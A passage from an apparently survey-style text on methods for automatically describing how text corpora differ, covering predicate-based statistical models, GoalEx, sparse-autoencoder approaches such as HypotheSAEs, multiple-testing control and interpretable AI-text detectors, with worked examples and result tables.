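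Planting a difference can also add unintended ones. Kempf and colleagues fine-tuned another model on risky financial advice, and both methods found the harmful advice. One method also correctly reported that the model's answers had become much shorter. Their average length had dropped from 496 tokens to 68. Checking that description only against a list of planted differences would have made it look false.

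*Searching for What Matters* (2026) argues that matching reported findings against a fixed list of answers is not enough. Its benchmark, OpenHypBench, contains 351 causal mechanisms planted in large data tables. Because the researchers know the whole process that generated each table, they could in principle verify a true finding that is missing from the list. This is much harder with text, since nobody can write down everything that determines the content of a review.

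### Variation between runs

The same system can return different lists from the same corpora, because it samples different texts and the proposer's wording varies. Published scores are often averages, which don't show this variation. Xu and colleagues ran each test ten times, and the standard deviation of surface similarity was usually between 0.1 and 0.2. An average of ten runs therefore has a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.06, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better. Some of the variation arose because the researchers drew new topics for each run, so a system would vary less on one fixed corpus pair.

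Pope and colleagues repeated their analysis three times on fixed pairs of models. When the two models differed a lot, an average of 108 out of 135 descriptions passed verification, with a standard deviation of 2.5. For a pair with subtler differences, the average was 41 and the standard deviation was 12.

Yet the researchers attribute only 0.02% of the total variance in their results to differences between runs. The likely explanation is that many of the subtler descriptions were close to the significance cut-off. The researchers measured a description's strength as the probability that a judge using it would score an answer from one model above an answer from the other, so 0.5 is chance. The descriptions that passed averaged 0.626, which barely changed between runs, but the weakest of them was 0.586. A slight change in strength could therefore move many descriptions across the cut-off. Two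 runs could also each validate 41 descriptions but agree on only some of them.

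## Statistical models whose parameters are sentences

The systems described so far give each predicate its own V and take no account of the other predicates in the list. This can hide a real difference. Suppose that 20% of the subsidiary's reviews and 60% of the parent's are about long flights, and that passengers mention lack of legroom at these invented rates:

| | Subsidiary | Parent |
|---|---|---|
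| Short flights | 30% | 15% |
| Long flights | 60% | 50% |
| All flights | 36% | 36% |

V is zero for "mentions lack of legroom" because more of the parent's reviews are about long flights, where complaints are common. Yet the subsidiary's passengers complain more on both long and short flights, which can only be seen by considering "mentions lack of legroom" and "is about a long flight" together. Separate scores also don't show when two predicates describe the same difference.

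Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* that methods for describing differences between datasets in effect learn a model with a single concept, which suits only simple classification tasks. V also requires exactly two corpora, but a researcher may have twenty corpora, a single collection to sort into groups, or a stream of messages that changes over time. Zhong and colleagues (2024) addressed all these cases by making predicates the parameters of ordinary statistical models.

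### Weights on predicates

In these models, each predicate has a weight, and a text's score is the sum of the weights of the predicates that are true of it. The probability of a text x is then

p(x) ∝ exp(w · [predicates true of x])

where w is the list of weights and the bracket is a list of ones and zeros, one for each predicate. In the paper's example, "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3. If a collection contains equal numbers of the four possible kinds of text, the probabilities are:

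| Kind of text | Score | exp(score) | Share of total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, not in English | 3 | 20.09 | 94.6% |
| Other topic, not in English | 0 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Sport, in English | −2 | 0.14 | 0.6% |
| Other topic, in English | −5 | 0.007 | 0.03% |

This *predicate-conditioned distribution* makes some texts in the collection more probable and others less, but it can't produce new ones.

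The model adds the weights, so being about sport multiplies a text's probability by about 20 whatever its language. If sport mattered only in English texts, the model would need a third predicate, such as "is in English and about sport".

### Clusters, trends and classes

Zhong and colleagues built three models from this distribution. The first sorts a collection into clusters, each defined by one predicate. Every text in a cluster is equally probable, and a text that fits no other cluster falls into a background cluster containing the whole collection.

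The fitting procedure looks for predicates that make the texts as probable as possible. In a collection of 2,048 texts, a text in the background cluster has a probability of 1/2,048 and takes 11 bits to encode (the base-2 logarithm of 2,048). A text in a cluster of 128 takes only 7 bits, so that cluster saves 4 × 128 = 512 bits. A predicate that is true of every text saves nothing, and one that is true of a single text saves only 11 bits. The model therefore favours predicates that are specific but still cover many texts.

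The second model describes change over time. It takes texts in date order and lets the weights drift, with a penalty of (λ/2) × (change in weight)² at each step, where the user sets λ. If the weight of "asks about flu symptoms" rises from 0 to 2 in a single step, the penalty is 2λ. Spreading the same rise evenly over ten steps reduces the penalty to 0.2λ, so the fitted trends are gradual unless the texts clearly show a jump.

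The third model is logistic regression, with the answers to the predicates in place of word counts. It learns a weight for each predicate in each class. With two classes and one predicate, this is the familiar task of finding the phrase that best separates A from B, and the weight is the log-odds ratio used for ranking words. For the original legroom figures of 40% and 24%, the weight is log[(0.40/0.60) / (0.24/0.76)] = 0.75. With more predicates, each weight measures a predicate's contribution after accounting for the others. In the table of flight lengths, legroom would get a positive weight despite its V of zero.

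### Fitting a direction, then naming it

Fitting the weights is routine, but the predicates are still phrases, which no program can adjust in small numerical steps. Zhong and colleagues get around this by temporarily replacing each predicate with something numerical. They use a text's *embedding*, a long list of numbers from a neural network, arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. A predicate such as "is sports-related" should roughly correspond to one direction in this space. The algorithm works as follows:

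1. Start with one direction per predicate, each copied from the embedding of a random text.
2. Replace each yes/no answer with the dot product of the text's embedding and the direction, which is larger the more closely they align. Improve the directions by gradient descent, alternating with the weights.
3. For each direction, sort a sample of texts by their dot products. Ask a language model what kind of text tends to come later in the list, and collect several candidate predicates.
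4. Have a verifier answer each candidate for the sampled texts, and rank the candidates by how well the answers correlate with the dot products. Use the best one as the first version of the predicate.
5. Find the predicate whose removal would harm the model least, and fit a new direction in its place while keeping the other predicates fixed. Name this direction as before, try the top five names and the old predicate in the model, and keep whichever fits best.
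6. Repeat the fifth step, ten times in the main experiments.

The classifier in the 2022 system always identified whatever best separated the corpora. Here, a new direction has to explain what the other predicates do not, so the language model is less likely to keep returning the same obvious difference.

This works only if the descriptions found so far leave something unexplained. If every text in A is in English and every text in B is in French, "is in English" already predicts perfectly which corpus a text comes from, so adding "is about sport" would not improve the classification model, even if A is mostly about sport.

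### GoalEx, a method built for clustering

A year earlier, *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) had introduced GoalEx, a method that only does clustering. The user states a goal, such as grouping comments by the reason for a complaint, and a language model reads samples and proposes 30 to 50 predicates. A second model checks every predicate against every text. The last step selects a fixed number of predicates so that, as nearly as possible, each text satisfies exactly one. A text that satisfies none adds a penalty of 1, and a text that satisfies several adds a penalty of λ for each predicate beyond the first, with λ usually 0.5.

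Suppose that, of 100 airline reviews, 40 complain about seats, 35 complain about delays and 25 praise the staff, with no overlap. Choosing those three predicates incurs no penalty. Replacing "praises the staff" with "is negative" would leave 25 reviews uncovered and cover the other 75 twice, for a penalty of 25 + 0.5 × 75 = 62.5 points. Standard software for integer linear programming, which optimises over whole-number choices, can usually find a good selection quickly.

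The stated goal mattered most when it wasn't about topic. Wang and colleagues generated 1,024 texts that varied in topic, language and writing style. When the goal was language, GoalEx scored an F1 of 0.97. Clustering with Instructor, an embedding model that accepts instructions, scored 0.25, slightly below random assignment, even though its instruction stated the goal. When the goal was style, GoalEx scored only 0.31 with its default models and 0.45 with stronger ones.

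On the encyclopedia entries, which were clustered by topic, GoalEx scored 0.71 and Instructor 0.82. In one run, GoalEx grouped animals and plants under "biology", which left the animal category matched with "lakes" at an F1 of 0.03. Wang and colleagues considered this mistake benign. The newer algorithm also produced a single predicate covering plants and animals on the same collection, so both methods can produce coarser groups than the reference answer.

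*RAILS* (2026) notes that GoalEx assumes the collection is complete before clustering starts. That is a problem for a company whose customers send new messages every day. *RAILS* describes a system that clusters texts incrementally and beats the strongest earlier language-model methods on average across six benchmarks.

### Tests with known answers

Zhong and colleagues tested the general algorithm on collections with known categories or planted trends. The clustering score is the average over the five document collections on which the predicates beat a topic model, with between 4 and 21 topics each. To test the time model, they took *New York Times* articles, some of them translated into other languages, and arranged 2,048 of them so that topics, places and languages became more and less common in slow waves. The classification test had 20 classes, each combining three predicates, such as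 articles about sport, in Japan, written in English. These are the F1 scores:

| Method | Clustering | Change over time | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model for predicates | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Directions, without replacing weak predicates | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Replacing weak predicates, without directions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Full method, texts in shuffled order | – | 0.47 | – |
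| GoalEx | 0.62 | – | – |

Both parts of the algorithm help on all three kinds of problem. The version without directions still tests new predicates in the model, but it picks them at random from the language model's suggestions. Directions help only if the embeddings reflect meaning. With embeddings that held no information about which texts are similar, the clustering score fell to 0.50, below the score without directions.

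Shuffling the articles removes the trends but leaves the same texts. A method that only listed common properties of the collection would score the same in both orders, so the drop from 0.64 to 0.47 shows that the model used the order. It still scored 0.47 after shuffling because topics and languages are easy to identify without trends.

The small lead over GoalEx is less convincing because it comes entirely from the congressional bills, where the newer general method scored 0.45 and GoalEx 0.33. On the other four collections, GoalEx was ahead by about 0.01 on average. The general method's main advantage is that it also handles problems other than clustering, since a user who wants a different kind of model only has to supply its loss function and a way to fit its weights.

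The wording of the predicates improved much less than their fit. On the clustering problems, surface similarity was 0.45 with plain prompting and 0.57 with both the full method and GoalEx.

### What the models found in real prompts

Zhong and colleagues also ran the time model on 1,000 first messages from WildChat. One of its four predicates described requests for writing, such as stories based on a given prompt, and these requests became more common over time. To judge whether the rise could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the messages 100 times and plotted the resulting range of frequencies. But the algorithm had selected this predicate because it varied over time, and the researchers kept it fixed across the shuffles. A stricter test would repeat the whole search on each shuffled set.

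The second example was a simulated social network, where the researchers knew the cause of the change. Its recommendation system promotes posts that most users will like, so liberal users gradually leave, and the system then promotes conservative posts even more. The time model, given only the promoted posts, found that more of them fit the descriptions "expresses patriotic sentiments" or "champions specific policies" over time, and fewer asked the audience a question. The researchers counted this as exactly recovering the trends towards conservative, political and less engaging posts. That is generous, because a reader would have to infer from "patriotic" that the posts were becoming more conservative.

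The researchers used the classification model to compare two language models that were prominent in 2024, Meta's Llama-3-70B and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The two had similar overall ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers to their prompt. Because models with similar ratings can have opposite strengths, the researchers split the prompts by which model's answer people had preferred and fitted three predicates. Llama-3-70B did better when the prompt "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question" and worse when it "presents a technical question" or "contains code snippets".

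The website's maintainers had reached a similar conclusion by hand. Both models are long out of date, so the result is only of historical interest, but the same analysis works for any pair of models with enough votes. It describes the prompts on which each model wins, but not what people liked about the answers. Two of the three predicates also describe largely the same prompts, which leaves little room for less obvious differences.

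### Cost and an outside test

Repetition among predicates was a general problem. When Zhong and colleagues divided WildChat messages into categories and subcategories, some categories overlapped heavily, and some subcategories didn't belong to the category above them. They suggested asking a language model to compare predicates and remove near-duplicates. They also cautioned that the predicates show correlations, not causes, and recommended the algorithm only for research.

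The larger practical problem is the number of verifier calls. Testing 100 predicates on 1,024 messages takes about 100,000 calls, which is why the researchers analysed so few of WildChat's million conversations. API rate limits constrained them more than fees, which came to at most $50 for all these applications.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) tested the algorithm on larger datasets against its own method, which needs far fewer verifier calls. The 2024 algorithm took 15 hours and cost $70 to predict a speaker's party from US congressional speeches, using only 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches. The newer method used all 114,000, took 18 minutes and cost $1.29.

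The 2024 algorithm was also much worse than the newer method at recovering known answers. In three tests, a text was labelled positive if it belonged to any of 5 or 15 chosen topics, and each method had to name those topics. The 2024 algorithm's F1 averaged 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the newer method. On three real prediction tasks, 24 of the 2024 algorithm's 60 predicates were significant on held-out data when considered together, compared with 45 of the newer method's 60.

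This comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, but it gave the 2024 algorithm more training texts than the algorithm's own paper had used and up to 50 times the competing method's budget. The design of the tests may explain much of the gap. If the label covers articles about highways and articles about *The Simpsons*, a direction that mixes the two can predict it well, and the language model then has to find one name for both. In the original clustering tests, each direction had to account for only one group of similar texts.

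### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* first answers a set of questions that people can understand and then predicts from those answers alone. The classification model is therefore a concept bottleneck model whose questions come from a language model. Researchers who work on concept bottleneck models mostly care about accurate predictions, whereas Zhong and colleagues judged their models mainly by whether the true predicates were recovered.

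The 2024 algorithm chooses the predicate that best fits the same texts it used to find it. The method of Feng and colleagues, BC-LLM, adds a check on held-out data to each replacement. It removes one predicate and finds the key phrases that best predict the label alongside the remaining predicates. A language model then suggests replacements based on phrases from one half of the data. In the basic version, the other half decides the outcome:

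chance of accepting the new predicate = min(1, L_new / L_old)

L is the probability that the model assigns to the held-out labels, using either the new or the old predicate. A new predicate that makes the labels more probable always replaces the old one, and one that makes them half as probable replaces it half the time. Accepting some worse predicates helps the search escape from a poor set.

BC-LLM returns many sets of predicates instead of a single best set, which shows how certain each predicate is. In a model predicting which heart-failure patients would return to hospital, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the sets and "substance dependence" in 6%. A user who saw only one set might wrongly conclude that the exact wording mattered.

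Adding four predicates from doctors' notes to the hospital's existing model raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.64. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who returned than to one who did not. The test included only 500 patients, and the 95% interval for the new AUC ran from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement could be due to chance. On average, four clinicians rated the predicates 2.5 out of 3 for relevance, and they rated predicates from other methods 2.1 or lower.

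*Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024) writes the entire model in words. One language model makes predictions by following a written prompt, and a second rewrites the prompt after seeing a batch of predictions and correct answers. The prompt can describe relationships that a sum of weights cannot. But because its sentences have no separate weights, a reader can't tell how much each one affects the predictions.

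### Reconstructing and comparing texts

Two newer methods look for a set of predicates without labels. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon et al., 2025) chooses predicates that help a language model predict the texts. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and suggests predicates. The system groups similar suggestions, keeps one from each group and drops those true of fewer than 5% of texts. A smaller model then tries to predict each text's words, given the predicates true of it. The system adds predicates one at a time, each time choosing the one that makes the texts most predictable. This discourages repetition, because a near-duplicate of an earlier choice should help little.

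This method recovered the known categories of encyclopedia entries, news articles and product reviews better than prompting GPT-4o with 100 texts did. It also came within 5% of its best scores with half as many predicates as prompting needed. However, the 5% cut-off would remove most rare differences.

Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, use differences of degree instead of yes/no predicates. A language model compares texts two at a time and writes down how they differ and which has more of each quality. A second call groups these remarks into shared features, such as years of experience in a job application. The statistical model then gives every text a score on every feature. If Δ is the difference between two texts' scores on a feature, then

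chance that the language model mentions the feature = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

chance that it then favours the first text = σ(Δ + β)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The statistical model estimates γ, how readily the language model mentions this feature, and β, the language model's bias towards the text shown first. With γ = −2 and β = 0, the language model would mention the feature 21% of the time if the two texts had equal scores. If the first text's score were higher by 2, it would mention the feature 50% of the time, and 88% of those mentions would favour the first text. Even a comparison that doesn't mention a feature is therefore evidence that the two texts have similar scores on it.

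Arnaudo and colleagues tested this on 200 artificial cover letters with 16 planted features. Their pairwise method recovered all 16, while GPT-5.4 recovered 13 after reading all the letters in one prompt. The pairwise method cost $3.45 and the single prompt $0.26, but spending the difference on repeated scoring did not help GPT-5.4 find the missing three. The statistical model also flagged features with unreliable scores, and removing them cut the list from 32 to 21 without losing a planted one. The planted features were nearly independent, which made them easier to separate than most real differences would be.

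The method also did reasonably well on real debates from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where the task was to predict which of two replies had changed someone's mind. It reached 62.1% accuracy using sixteen features, including concrete illustrations and structured rebuttals, compared with 63.8% for an older set of 3,205 hand-designed features. Using only the number of words in each reply gave 59.3%. With 800 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of more than three points.

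## Finding candidates with sparse autoencoders

Zhong and colleagues' 2024 algorithm fitted numerical directions and then asked a language model to name them. But it fitted new directions for every problem and had to check each proposed name against thousands of texts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions once, before any corpora are compared. A program can then measure every direction in every text and use statistics to pick the few whose values differ between the corpora. The language model only has to name those.

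### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate layer. In an SAE, this layer can be larger than the input, but only a few of its values can be nonzero at a time. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that SAEs are designed this way because a large dataset covers very many concepts, but a single text contains only a few.

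For a text with embedding x, a common version computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest, and any negative values, to zero. Each number in z is a *feature*, and a feature that isn't zero is *active*. Training adjusts the weights, W and b, so that the reconstruction x̂ is as close as possible to x over many texts. Another version replaces TopK with a penalty on the sum of the features. Neither version is given a list of concepts to look for.

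Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, but airline reviews have three subjects. The SAE could learn the direction (1, 0) for seats, (−0.5, 0.87) for delays and (−0.5, −0.87) for staff. A review about delays has the embedding (−1, 1.74). Its dot products with the three directions are about −1, 2 and −1, so with K = 1 the SAE keeps only the delay feature active, with a value of 2. Multiplying the delay direction by 2 reconstructs the embedding, (−1, 1.74).

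The first number of the embedding could not identify the subject by itself, because it is also −1 for a review about staff, (−1, −1.74). Individual numbers inside real language models similarly mix concepts, which makes them hard to name. SAE features are usually easier to name, but each one still starts as a number without a description.

### Selecting first and naming afterwards

HypotheSAEs, the method of Movva and colleagues, trains an SAE with about a thousand features on 1,536-dimensional embeddings of the texts under study. A regression then uses all the features to predict a target, such as which corpus a text came from, a star rating, or which of two answers a person preferred. A LASSO penalty sets most of the regression's weights to exactly zero, and a search adjusts the penalty until the desired number of features is left, usually 20. Other statistical models would also work here,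 so Xu and colleagues could add a step that accounts for other variables.

GPT-4o names a feature by reading ten texts in which the feature is strong and ten in which it is weak, then writing a predicate that fits only the first group. Movva and colleagues chose weak, nonzero values for the second group because these near misses lead to more precise names, though Xu and colleagues describe that group as texts in which the feature is zero. If a feature responds to complaints about legroom, the near misses might be complaints about narrow seats, which would rule out a name like "complains about the seats". GPT-4o writes three names, a cheaper model applies each to 200 texts, and the system keeps the name that best matches the feature.

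A good name should be nearly as informative as the feature itself. Movva and colleagues prove a version of this using the *separation score*, S. For two corpora, S is the share of A among texts that have a property, minus the share of A among texts that lack it, ignoring the sign. They show that

S(name) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the feature and without the named property)

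Here precision is how often the feature is active when the name applies, and recall is how often the name applies when the feature is active. If both are 0.84 and the feature is active in 10% of texts, δ is 0.16/0.9, or about 0.18. If the feature has an S of 0.30, its name must then have an S of at least 0.12. This guarantee is weak in practice. When the method was used to find what makes people click on headlines, only one of its 15 significant descriptions had an S above 0.16, so the descriptions themselves still need checking on held-out data.

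S can also be much higher than validity, V, for rare properties. If the two corpora are the same size, the legroom predicate, true of 40% of A and 24% of B, has an S of 0.18 and a V of 0.16. A predicate about reporting an emergency landing, true of 2% of A and none of B, has a V of only 0.02 but an S of 0.51, because every such review comes from A. The LASSO would probably still drop this predicate, since it improves the prediction for very few texts.

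### Comparison with prompting, topics and phrases

The comparison in which the 2024 algorithm did badly also included HypoGeniC, which prompts a model with its mistakes, and BERTopic, a topic model that clusters embeddings. The F1 column shows the average over the three tests with known topics. The next three columns show how many of 20 descriptions were significant on held-out data when considered together, and the last column shows the cost for the congressional speeches.

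| Method | F1, known topics | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.57 | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.51 | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| 2024 algorithm | 0.21 | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.17 | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

BERTopic came close on the known topics, the task it was designed for. It failed on headlines, probably because the data paired headlines for the same article, which differ more in wording than in topic. HypotheSAEs found that readers clicked more when a headline mentioned surprise and less when it contained a question addressed to them.

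HypoGeniC's descriptions predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than those from HypotheSAEs. But its most predictive ones, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restate the rating. HypotheSAEs returned more specific complaints, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices. Three researchers rated the significant descriptions for headlines and speeches, and a majority found 23 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs both helpful and interpretable, compared with 7 from BERTopic, which came second.

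To see how much the SAE contributed, Movva and colleagues also tested three versions of the method that left it out and kept the other steps. The best of these produced 30 significant descriptions out of 60, compared with 45 for the full method. Its names also fitted their features less well, with an F1 of 0.64 instead of 0.84. The SAE therefore accounts for much of the method's lead, though the best version without it still produced more significant descriptions than any competing method.

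For the speeches, an earlier study had listed 300 two- and three-word phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant descriptions from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. Of the 33 descriptions, 28 remained significant after accounting for the phrases. The phrase "oil companies" is more typical of Democrats but doesn't show whether they approve of the companies, whereas the corresponding description, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", does. The comparison may understate how well word counts can predict party, because a classifier that used every word might have done better than one limited to 300 phrases.

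### A reader model with 65,536 features

HypotheSAEs needs thousands of texts to train its SAE. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) avoids this by using an existing SAE with 65,536 features, trained on a million chatbot conversations. Llama 3.3 70B processes the texts as a "reader", and the SAE converts the model's internal activity into features. The texts can come from people or from any other model.

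This SAE produces features for every token. Jiang and colleagues count a feature as present in a text if it activates on at least one token, and subtract its frequency in B from its frequency in A. This difference is V, with "activates the feature" as the predicate. They take the features with the largest differences, up to 200, have a language model rename them using examples from the corpora, and ask it to combine them into at most ten descriptions. A judge then checks each description against the texts.

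One test used pairs of corpora with a known difference, either film descriptions from different genres or chatbot answers rewritten in different tones. GPT-5 rated the surface similarity between the known difference and the existing names of the top five features, and was told to use the closest match. The features averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. Giving GPT-5 both sets of texts and asking for the main difference in one sentence did better on genres (0.90) and about as well on tones (0.78), with only one attempt instead of five.

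The SAE did better when Jiang and colleagues compared one model with nine others, all from 2025 or earlier. For example, Grok-4 asked for more context or details 46 percentage points more often than the next model, GPT-5. The competing methods had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the answers prompt by prompt and then summarised or clustered its remarks. On average, the SAE's descriptions had larger differences in frequency according to the judge, and they cost less, measured in millions of tokens:

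| Comparison | SAE | Summarised remarks | Clustered remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| A fine-tuned model with its original | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Answers with and without a note about testing or deployment | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

When many models were compared, the SAE was seven to eight times cheaper because the reader processes each model's answers only once, whatever they are later compared with. With only two sets of answers, it was about twice as cheap, and its descriptions covered no more of the distinctive answers than the other methods' did, and sometimes slightly fewer. Kempf and colleagues tested both approaches directly and also found simple language-model methods competitive.

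### Ten planted texts among a thousand

Because features are numbers, a program can also search for pairs that occur together unusually often in a single corpus. Jiang and colleagues measure this with *normalised pointwise mutual information*:

NPMI = log[P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))] / −log P(both)

NPMI is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. For example, if two features occur in the same ten texts out of 1,000 and nowhere else, their NPMI is log(100)/log(100) = 1. The program keeps only pairs of features whose names have dissimilar meanings, to skip obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

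The researchers planted ten texts with an unusual combination of features, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules in slang, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model that received all 1,000 texts and could report up to ten correlations found the combinations in some runs but not others. The runs differed only in the order of the texts, and the model's randomness setting was zero.

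With 10,000 texts, the language model read ten batches of 1,000. When 1% of the texts were planted, it reported the baseball combination in all ten batches but the Croatian combination in only one. When 0.2% were planted, about two per batch, it missed three of the four planted correlations in every batch.

The way the researchers counted success favored the SAE. They searched its list of pairs for names containing keywords such as "Slavic" and "emoji", which they could do only because they already knew the answer. A real user would have to read through the list, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge takes some effort.

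In 10,000 training examples for the language model Tulu-3, the researchers found a correlation they had not planted. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems contained "I hope it is correct". The trained model had learned the phrase and also used it for some programming questions, particularly those with several parts and a named character. A language model searching the same examples had missed the correlation.

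### Testing thousands of features at once

Tests on features need the same safeguards against false positives as tests on words and descriptions. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives an example with 10,000 features, of which 100 really differ. Even if a test at the usual 5% significance level detects all 100, about 83% of the reported differences will be false.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real differences. Carlson's method instead limits the probability of k or more false alarms. With k = 5, it works as follows:

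1. For each text, take the amount by which every feature differs from its average. Multiply all of a text's amounts by the same random number, and recompute the test statistic for every feature.
2. Record the fifth-largest statistic. Repeat many times, and use the value that the fifth-largest exceeds in only 5% of rounds as the cut-off.
3. Report every feature whose real statistic is above the cut-off. If there are at least five, calculate a new cut-off for the remaining features and continue until no more pass.

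Five or more false alarms occur only if the fifth-largest chance result is above the cut-off, which happens at most 5% of the time. Using one random number per text preserves the correlations between features, so the cut-off can be lower than Bonferroni's, which allows for the worst case. The mathematics requires a small k and many texts, but there can be many more features than texts.

Carlson applied this to four published experiments in which researchers had randomly assigned people to different groups and collected their writing:

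| What people wrote | Texts | Features | Found, k = 1 | Found, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of inflation, with or without reading an expert's account of pent-up demand | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Causes of inflation, after news about inflation or about tourism | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Why someone opposed defunding the police, with or without a sign that an article had persuaded them | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
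| Work emails, with or without access to ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

Up to four false alarms matter little among 162 results, but they could be nearly a quarter of 17. In simulations, the method's error rate stayed within its limit except in the smallest samples, so the result for 138 emails calls for more caution.

In the first experiment, the original researchers had coded the answers by hand and reported that the group that read about pent-up consumer demand mentioned an energy crisis less often. Carlson found no drop in features about energy in this group, but found fewer mentions of the war in Ukraine and of international actors. Carlson also found more mentions of greed and President Biden, which the hand coding had missed.

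### Wrong names and missing concepts

The guarantee covers the features but not their names. After testing, Carlson has one language model name each feature from the ten texts where it is strongest. A second model then uses the name to predict whether the feature is active in held-out texts, and a name counts as good if more than 75% of the predictions are correct. This standard is too easy to meet for rare features. If a feature is active in 10% of texts, a name that leads the model to predict "inactive" every time will score 90%.

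A feature's name also depends on the texts used to write it. Carlson warns that the names supplied with an existing SAE usually describe its features poorly on new kinds of text. In Jiang and colleagues' film test, the name of the top feature for musicals began "Constructing or developing a creative scenario" and received no credit.

An SAE can't detect a concept for which it has no feature. The features it learns depend on its training data, so an SAE trained on chatbot conversations may have few for, say, medical notes. In the SAE that Jiang and colleagues used, only 61,521 of the 65,536 features had names, perhaps because its developers had removed many harmful ones. The results could therefore miss a difference in harmful content. SAEs are also prone to *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stays inactive when a more specific one activates instead. A feature for complaints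 about seats might stay inactive when the complaint is about legroom, so complaints about seats would seem rarer than they are.

Many features describe words or punctuation instead of meaning. One of Carlson's discoveries was "the word 'a/an' before 'result'". Three discoveries from the ChatGPT emails responded to the same phrase, "I hope this email finds you well", so the 128 discoveries represent far fewer than 128 separate differences. Jiang and colleagues' system likewise reported that a model used "The" to introduce a problem more often after a note that it was being evaluated. The difference was real, at 19 percentage points, but it is of little use to most readers.

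Counting a feature as present when a single token activates it also favours longer texts. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000 by chance, it will appear in about 10% of texts with 100 tokens and 39% of texts with 500. Two corpora whose texts differ only in length could seem to differ in thousands of concepts. Carlson cut the emails at 1,500 characters, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it when many emails are shorter.

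### Unknown concepts and known ones

SAEs have done poorly in other uses. Peng and colleagues discuss two large evaluations from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, and found that those built on SAE features did no better than those built on the model's ordinary activations. Wu and colleagues found that simple methods such as prompting were better than SAEs both at detecting 500 concepts and at making a model write about a chosen one. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

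Peng and colleagues argue that these results concern concepts the user has already specified. An SAE's reconstruction contains no more information than the original activations, so it has no natural advantage in detecting a known concept. In describing how corpora differ, however, the task is to find the concept. A list of thousands of possible concepts, each already measured in every text, is valuable for this even if the measurements are imperfect.

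The argument fits the evidence from HypotheSAEs, though Peng and Movva led both papers. It fits the film test less well, because GPT-5 also had to discover an unknown difference there and did better without an SAE. Prompting may be enough when the difference is obvious and the texts fit in one prompt, while SAEs help more with rare patterns and repeated comparisons. The argument also supports using an SAE only to propose descriptions, since checking a description means detecting a known concept. Movva and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both use a language model for checking.

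### Detectors that people can inspect

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to compare AI-written and human-written text. Schools and publishers use detectors to accuse people of submitting AI-written work, but the most accurate detectors give no reasons that the accused could challenge.

Dugan and colleagues took SAE features from four layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and had a second model describe each one. To test a description, the second model used it to predict how strongly the feature would activate on each of 50 texts. The researchers kept a feature only if the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations was above 0.7. Unlike Carlson's accuracy score, rank correlation doesn't reward a description that never applies. A logistic regression then classified texts using only the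 remaining features, so a user can see which features contributed most to each classification.

These are the AUC scores for texts like those in training and for two collections from other sources:

| Classifier | Similar texts | New collection 1 | New collection 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma fine-tuned as a detector | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Grammar and punctuation features | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
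| All SAE features | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Only well-described SAE features | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

Removing the poorly described features reduced accuracy very little. On the first new collection, with the cut-off set to flag 5% of human texts, the well-described features caught 89% of AI texts and the fine-tuned detector caught 53%. The SAE may not explain all of this difference, because its features came from a version of Gemma that nobody had trained to detect AI text, and the main comparison didn't include a classifier using that version's ordinary activations. When the researchers took the features from the fine-tuned detector instead, the AUC on this collection was only 0.824. Those features are less accurate on new texts, but they are the ones to examine for explaining what that detector is doing.

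## Comparing the outputs of two language models

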